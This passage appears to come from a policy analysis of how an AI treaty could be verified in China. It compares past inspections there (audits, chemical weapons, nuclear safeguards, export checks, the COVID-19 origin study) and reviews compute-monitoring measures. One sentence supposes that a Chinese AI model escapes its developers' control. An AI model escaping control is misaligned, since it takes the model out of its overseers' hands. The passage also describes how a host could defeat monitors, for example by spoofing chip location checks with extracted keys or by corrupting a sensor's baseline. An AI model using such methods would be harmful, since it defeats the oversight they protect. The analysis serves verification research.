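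In 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an additional protocol into force. In most countries, such a protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared activities. China's version mainly requires it to report nuclear work it does with countries that have no nuclear weapons. This helps the IAEA find secret programmes in those countries, but it doesn't let inspectors look for one in China.

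The IAEA's annual conclusion covers only the selected sites. It reports that nuclear material there remained in peaceful use, or that the country withdrew it as the agreement allows. The other four nuclear-weapon states have similar exceptions, and the United States also excludes its military sites.

A country can also end voluntary disclosure without breaching any agreement. From the late 1990s, China and eight other countries told the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. China stopped after 2017, while it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce much more plutonium. Inspectors had no grounds to object because the declarations were voluntary.

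### American checks on exported goods

American officials also visit Chinese companies to see whether sensitive US goods are where the buyer said they would be. The US Commerce Department calls these visits end-use checks. An officer might ask to see a machine, match its serial number to the export papers and ask what the company makes with it.

China doesn't let American officers carry out these checks alone. Under a 2004 understanding, the Commerce Department sends its request to China's commerce ministry, which arranges the visit and accompanies the officers. The agreement left the ministry a good deal of control over timing, and by 2022 the American side was complaining of long delays. The pandemic caused some of them, because foreign officials had trouble travelling inside China.

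When the US Commerce Department can't check a buyer, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters selling to that company then have to do more paperwork and lose some exemptions from licensing. In February 2022 the department added 33 Chinese companies and institutions to the list. But China's Ministry of Commerce faced no deadline for allowing a check, so its delay could keep a company on the list indefinitely.

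On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on AI chips, the US Commerce Department set a deadline for these checks. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin moving the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to supply companies on that list and are unlikely to get one. The department also added 31 more Chinese entities to the Unverified List that day.

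The visits soon resumed. In mid-December the department removed 25 Chinese entities from the Unverified List after completing its checks with the Chinese government's help. In August 2023 it removed another 27, about a week before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. The department judged the results of its checks itself. The timing of the August removals suggests diplomacy may have helped.

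Little public information is available about how the visits went in 2026. The checks will matter more if the United States allows more advanced AI chips into China, but they start from export papers. An officer can use these to confirm that a known buyer still has its chips, but smuggled chips have no accurate records to follow, and the Chinese commerce ministry is very unlikely to help the officer find them.

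### The origin of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) had the weakest rights of the five. It can't send investigators into a country without the government's consent, and it couldn't threaten China with a penalty. In May 2020 its member states, including China, asked it to study where the virus came from. WHO and China then agreed on a joint study by 17 international and 17 Chinese experts.

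The foreign experts arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases of COVID-19. They spent two weeks in quarantine, then about two weeks visiting sites that included hospitals, the Huanan seafood market and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Chinese teams had already done much of the research, and the visitors mainly reviewed the results.

The main dispute was over patient records. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases but received only a summary. Investigators normally want a line for each patient, with symptoms, dates and contacts, so they can look for patterns others have missed. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that the experts had seen a great deal of material in Wuhan, but Chinese law didn't allow some of it to be copied or taken away.

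The joint WHO-China report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" origin of COVID-19. Both sides had to agree on that conclusion, so Chinese experts helped judge a question in which their government had a large stake. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report didn't recommend specific further studies of it. When the report was published, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the theory needed more investigation. The United States and 13 other governments also criticised the restricted access to data. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it.

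WHO then set up an independent advisory group, which reported on 27 June 2025. The group found that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to humans. But it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, because China hadn't provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, enough detail about the animals in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. Other governments also hadn't given the group the intelligence assessments it had requested.

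China says it shared what it could, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the virus's complete genome among the information it gave the world. The genome was valuable because vaccine makers started work from it. But a Shanghai laboratory published a sequence on 11 January 2020, before the authorities released theirs, and officials closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". The genome also doesn't answer the advisory group's questions about the early patients, animals and laboratories.

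### Legal power, interest and penalties

| Case | Access promised | Access given | Who judged the result | What China risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Any firm, complete papers, all staff | Complete in 2022; American suspicions since | The PCAOB | A trading ban on over 200 companies |
| Chemical weapons | Declared plants; other sites on challenge | 508 industry visits by the end of 2024; no known challenge | The OPCW, mostly in confidence | Breaking a treaty |
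| Nuclear safeguards | Sites that China lists | A handful of sites | The IAEA | Little |
| Export checks | Visits that the ministry arranges | Long delays, then dozens of companies cleared | The US Commerce Department | Loss of American supplies for the company |
| COVID-19 | A joint study | Site visits and summaries; no raw patient data | The joint team, then a WHO advisory group | Criticism |

The Chinese government's power over companies explains little of this variation, because the government could have ordered auditors to open their files in 2012 as easily as in 2022. Its laws on giving information to foreigners became stricter between those years. A 2020 revision of the Securities Law and the 2021 Data Security Law both forbade handing over documents without official approval, but officials then approved the transfers.

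Once Beijing had decided to cooperate, its powers helped the foreign inspectors. The securities regulator delivered large batches of documents on time and got every witness to appear, which an American agency facing reluctant firms and their lawyers might not have managed. During the pandemic, Beijing used similar powers to restrict information. In January 2020 health officials ordered some laboratories to destroy virus samples or hand them to approved institutions, and later said this was for safety. Scientists also needed official approval to publish research on the origin of the virus.

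The audit and export cases are the best evidence that penalties work. In both, China delayed or refused for years, then cooperated within months of a credible threat to its companies. The PCAOB credits the 2020 law for its access. The agency has reason to praise a law that strengthened it, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

Russia offers a rough comparison, since it faced the same deadlines under the export rule. In December 2022, when the Commerce Department removed the 25 Chinese entities from its Unverified List, it moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Moscow was still preventing checks. The threat worked on China but not on Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine and had much less American trade left to lose.

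China's economy was also weak in 2022, and the government wanted to reassure foreign investors after its crackdown on technology companies. It lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in early December, which made visits easier. These factors may have helped, but they don't easily explain why Beijing gave way on audit secrecy in August. Travel was still difficult then, and the PCAOB's inspectors had to work in Hong Kong.

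The effect of a penalty depends on whom it threatens and when, as well as on its size. The SEC's case threatened the audit firms with a temporary ban from auditing American-listed companies, and that wasn't enough to start regular inspections. The 2020 law threatened hundreds of companies, many of them with owners and managers who had influence in Beijing. It also set a deadline of three years, which Congress shortened to two in December 2022, so China would have had less time if it had withdrawn its cooperation.

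China can also put pressure on countries that ask for inspections. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into COVID-19 in April 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. It officially blamed unfair pricing, but few people in Australia believed that. A government that expects such a response may decide not to ask for an inspection, and a small country has little it can threaten China with in return.

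Penalties may have been less important for chemical weapons, where China had accepted inspections under a treaty that also bound its rivals. China's chemical industry also benefits from membership, because members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty. This gives China a continuing reason to cooperate, so the other side doesn't need to make a new threat before each visit.

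### Which cases resemble an AI inspection?

The audit inspections are the closest match for examining training logs. In both, inspectors read detailed records that a company made for its own use, compare them with each other and question the people who wrote them. The PCAOB's three conditions could go into an AI agreement almost unchanged. Inspectors would choose which data centres and training runs to inspect, see complete logs and interview any engineer involved.

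But the PCAOB was looking for bad auditing by private firms. Beijing had little reason to protect the auditors, and it too wanted honest accounts from Chinese companies. The equivalent under an AI agreement would be looking for violations by companies, not testing whether the government had ordered them to lie. PetroChina and the others could also delist from New York and stop giving foreigners their audit papers without breaking any agreement. If China could withdraw its most sensitive laboratories from an AI agreement as easily, inspectors would have access only to the less important ones.

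Export checks most resemble a chip count, because an officer visits a known site and compares the equipment with a list. But the American deadline would be too slow for AI. A company could finish a month-long forbidden run, like the one in the earlier example, and delete its logs before the first 60 days were over. The visits also depended on China's commerce ministry, which would help only against a violation by a company rather than the state.

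The chemical inspections are a good model for routine visits to declared sites, including the role of domestic officials, but their slow pace wouldn't suit AI. Chemical inspectors can leave many plants unvisited for years because most are unlikely to make weapons. Only a few dozen Chinese data centres may be large enough for a frontier training run, so AI inspectors could visit each of them several times a year, and smaller sites less often.

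An AI agreement would resemble nuclear safeguards only if it let each country exclude its military computing, which Washington and Beijing would probably both want. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips at listed sites did permitted work, much as the IAEA checks the use of uranium and plutonium, but a ministry could train a larger model elsewhere. The agreement might forbid that model, whereas safeguards allow nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons, so the exclusion would remove much of the agreement's value.

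Of these cases, the COVID-19 mission was the least like a routine AI inspection and the most like an inquiry after an accident or an accusation. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, other countries would ask for the original logs from the days before to learn how it happened. The laboratory or its supervisors might be to blame, so the government would have strong reasons to offer a summary instead of the logs. Other governments might hide their own mistakes for the same reasons, but China's control over its laboratories makes hiding them easier.

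Officials could use Liang's defence of the joint study in AI inspections too. They could let inspectors read records on a screen but forbid copies, and claim to have given full access. Reading records on a screen may be enough to count chips. But to find an inconsistency across months of training logs, inspectors would need time with the data and their own software, which they could perhaps use inside the data centre.

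None of the five groups tried the most difficult kind of inspection in China, which is entering an undeclared government site over the hosts' objections, as inspectors did in Iraq. Nobody could therefore predict from these cases whether Beijing would let inspectors in if satellite images suggested that the army was running a secret AI data centre.

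## How could an agreement depend less on the host's word?

Other countries can rely less on a host's word if some of their evidence comes from sources the host doesn't control, and if the host faces consequences for refusing access. No single measure is enough against a government with full control over its companies. Combining several measures would make a state-directed violation much riskier, but the most precise ones aren't ready, and many would fail to detect a training run at a site that outsiders don't know about.

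### What a second source of evidence adds

In the earlier example, a clean inspection reduced a rival's suspicion of the Chinese state only from 10% to 9.2%. Suppose the rival also has a separate check, such as foreign intelligence on chip shipments, which finds no sign of a violation in 95% of cases where China is complying and in 40% of violations, whoever is behind them.

| | Probability before | Chance of a clean inspection | Chance that the check stays silent | Probability after both |
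|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80% | 95% | 95% | 94.3% |
| Company-level violation | 10% | 30% | 40% | 1.6% |
| State-directed violation | 10% | 80% | 40% | 4.2% |

The calculation is the same as before, with one more factor in each row. The chance of a state-directed violation falls by more than half because the second check is much better than the inspection at detecting one. If the check raised an alarm after a clean inspection, the chance of compliance would drop to 37% and the chance of a state-directed violation would rise to 46%.

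This holds only if the host can't influence both checks. Multiplying the chances assumes that a government that has fooled the inspectors is no more likely to have fooled the other check. If officials could stop that check from raising an alarm in 95% of state-directed violations, the estimated probability of such a violation would end at 9.4%, slightly higher than after the inspection alone.

Baker and colleagues apply the same idea on a larger scale, proposing six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

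In China the layers would probably be less independent than that. Fear of prison would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Officials who kept inspectors out of a building could disable its sensors and network taps at the same time.

### Evidence from outside

Satellites can observe sites without the host's permission, but they mainly find large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

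At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need about ten months to reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations. A government willing to wait that long could therefore exceed the cap from a building that looks like a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals them, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

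One suggested way to hide chips is to put them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether states could do this at the scale frontier training needs. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build such a site, so a state that hired one would create more potential informants.

Electricity records could reveal a building with the high, steady load of a data center, but smelters and paper mills have similar loads. The Chinese state also owns the main grid companies, so their records wouldn't reassure a rival that distrusts Beijing.

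Chip supply records are harder for China to falsify because many of the suppliers are abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for many forbidden training runs. Chips from Chinese factories would be a separate problem, because without inspectors there, the production figures would come from the host.

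Once inspectors know about a chip, they could check remotely that it hasn't moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and leave a small device at the declared address to answer in its place.

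National intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and informants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California protects such work. It would let each country use its national technical means of verification in line with international law, and would ban countries from interfering with each other's means or deliberately concealing things from them. The wording comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state willing to hide a data centre would also break the ban on concealment, but the concealment might be easier to prove than the training.

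### Visits at short notice

The draft treaty lets a country request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of approval, and foreign officials may meanwhile watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. The host probably couldn't remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment unseen in that time, but it could easily delete logs or send the engineers home.

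The bigger weakness is that each inspection needs the consent of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That rule wouldn't work with two members, but they could give each other a fixed number of visits with no veto. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A host can always refuse inspectors, but everyone can see that it has done so. Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START in August 2022, and the United States later declared this a violation.

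The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, far too few for random checks to work. Suppose China has 40 large data centres and one of them carries out a forbidden run that lasts a month. Inspectors who picked sites and dates at random would have about a 4% chance of visiting that site during that month. Outside evidence therefore has to guide these surprise visits. The draft requires continuous monitoring of declared sites, with inspectors there in person at first.

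Managed access could still leave a room on the site that inspectors can't enter. An agreement could count every chip the host won't show as unexplained computing. If a meter on the room's power cable shows that the room can hold at most 500 chips, those chips could do at most 360,000 chip-hours a month and would need over a year and a half to reach the 10²⁵ cap. Inspectors could tolerate one such room, but not one at every site.

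An agreement also needs a penalty for delay. The draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about its conduct and five days to explain itself. After that, the council can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, so the accused country could block the penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A penalty, such as a halt to chip exports, could then start automatically the day after a missed deadline. Deadlines backed by trade penalties seem to have worked on China before. A rival might demand visits to sensitive sites just to trigger the penalty, which is a good reason to limit the number of visits.

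### Devices that both sides have examined

The most revealing evidence inside a declared data centre would come from the AI chips, which could keep signed records of the programs they ran. But Baker and colleagues expect the security features of existing chips to have flaws that a determined state could exploit, and manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chip designs, including Huawei's.

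Separate devices are easier to agree on because they can be simple. Both governments could examine a published design. The host could take apart a random sample to look for spying equipment, while the inspectors seal the rest and check the seals later.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only these fingerprints, and an optical splitter lets the host see exactly what they receive. The inspectors can later ask for the original data behind any fingerprint, and a trusted facility checks it without showing it to them.

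The device is meant to stop a laboratory from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Someone could still carry a model's weights out on a portable drive, so the design relies on someone physically monitoring the site. The device is still only a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

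Sensors could detect the hidden work directly. In the newest test, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (answering prompts or sitting idle), then used software to flag any current that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, usually within about three seconds.

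The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 in that recording, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so nothing showed that it had failed. A host that controls the chip during the recording could add training in the same way. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

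Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, and his disguises didn't adapt to the detector. Earlier, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. The software was 97% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of model, according to Kimpson, but caught only 48% to 88% of one disguised form of training until they added a second test.

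A cruder method is to slow the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links would carry text to and from users but not the constant updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The host might still get around the limit by laying a hidden cable or developing training methods that need less communication.

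### Re-running part of a training run

A laboratory regularly saves snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive snapshots, repeat the declared training between them and check whether it turns the first into the second. An obvious way to hide a forbidden run is to log the chips' time as other training that never took place, and this check would expose the false log.

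A few random checks can catch a large lie. The forbidden run in the first example needed 2 million of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so hiding it would require falsifying at least 28% of the logged chip-hours. If each check reliably exposed a false entry, ten checks spread at random over the month's chip-hours would catch the lie about 96% of the time.

A skilled forger could weaken individual checks, for example by creating snapshots that appear to follow from each other. *SciCheck* (2026) adds statistical tests for this. A forger might fill a gap by copying genuine snapshots, so one test looks for stretches that closely match the snapshots taken exactly one pass through the training data earlier.

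The host could also list only real jobs but exaggerate how long they took. If a job needs 70 hours and the host logs 100, the chips have 30 hours free for other work. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, but nobody yet has a complete way to calculate how fast a given job should run on a given cluster.

Both sides must also trust the computer that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips, while the host controls the surrounding rooms and searches everyone who leaves. The host could then protect its code without being able to tamper with the test. Scher and Thiergart call the need for such a facility "a tall order".

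### Private interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a hidden site that no sensor covers, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, but they warn that automation could shrink these teams.

Employees in China would find it hard to speak to inspectors without the state noticing. An encrypted message is little use to an engineer whose office has cameras and whose computer the police can search. Baker and colleagues propose that the host send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to an office that the inspectors secure. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so an employee who reported something wouldn't stand out. Inspectors could also show engineers the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their work and ask whether those parts are true.

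In the earlier example of 200 people, if private visits raised each person's chance of talking from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one talks would rise from 18% to 63%.

The host could still coach its staff, send impostors or leave the people at a secret site off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and test whether someone presented as a chip engineer knows the job. Threats against an engineer's family would be much harder to counter.

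The draft treaty is weaker on interviews than on whistleblowers. It lets the home state oversee interviews with researchers "to ensure no misconduct", and few Chinese engineers would accuse their government with an official in the room. For whistleblowers, it forbids retaliation, makes mistreatment a violation of the agreement, cancels secrecy contracts that would stop them from reporting, and obliges the parties to offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. But a suspected whistleblower under an exit ban couldn't leave the country to take up asylum.

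### Which measures can use Chinese powers

Several of these measures would work better if Chinese officials used their powers over companies to support them. The officials shouldn't control the step that produces the evidence, though:

| Measure | What Chinese authorities could do | What must work without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Make companies register their chips and report moves | Foreign suppliers' records, satellites and intelligence |
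| Short-notice visits | Order a company to open its rooms and keep staff on site | The choice of site and date |
| Sensors and network devices | Order companies to install them and punish tampering | The seals, supervision of the first recordings, and the analysis |
| Re-running training | Order companies to keep logs, code, data and snapshots | The choice of samples and the inspectors' chips |
| Interviews | Make named staff attend and give them written permission to answer | The conversation |
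| Whistleblowing | Change the law to protect people who report violations | A private way to reach inspectors, and asylum |

An order to preserve records would have to come before training starts. The existing six-month rule for network logs wouldn't be enough, but a new rule could make companies keep everything needed to repeat a large training run, for as long as the agreement requires. If the snapshots were then missing, China could hardly blame a laboratory's carelessness, since it has the power to make the laboratory keep them.

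Making staff available for interviews is more delicate, because a summons from the state security organs would get an engineer to the interview but would also frighten them. It would be better for a civilian ministry to pass on the inspectors' list of interviewees and stay out of the interviews.

### What is not ready in late 2026

Visits, cameras, interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 technical measures by feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are still in research and development. These include meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and off-switches built into hardware. External sensors have worked in small experiments but have not yet been used at a real data centre whose owner wants to deceive inspectors.

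Methods to prove which data went into a model also need more research before inspectors can use them, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The paper adds that a violator could develop better training methods on a small secret cluster, then use them in a large run that inspectors are watching. That run might stay below the cap and still produce a much stronger model than anyone expected.

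Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips that can't reliably report their own location, and temporary access to the code would make it easier to infer what the chips are doing from their power use. But less mature technology requires the host to show more to foreigners, which gives it more reason to worry about espionage.

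If neither technology nor access is good enough for verification, the draft treaty would have the host turn the chips off, with inspectors or other approved methods used to confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats this as a last resort, because the country would lose the economic benefit of its existing AI services as well as the ability to train new models. Inspectors could still confirm only that the chips they knew about were off.
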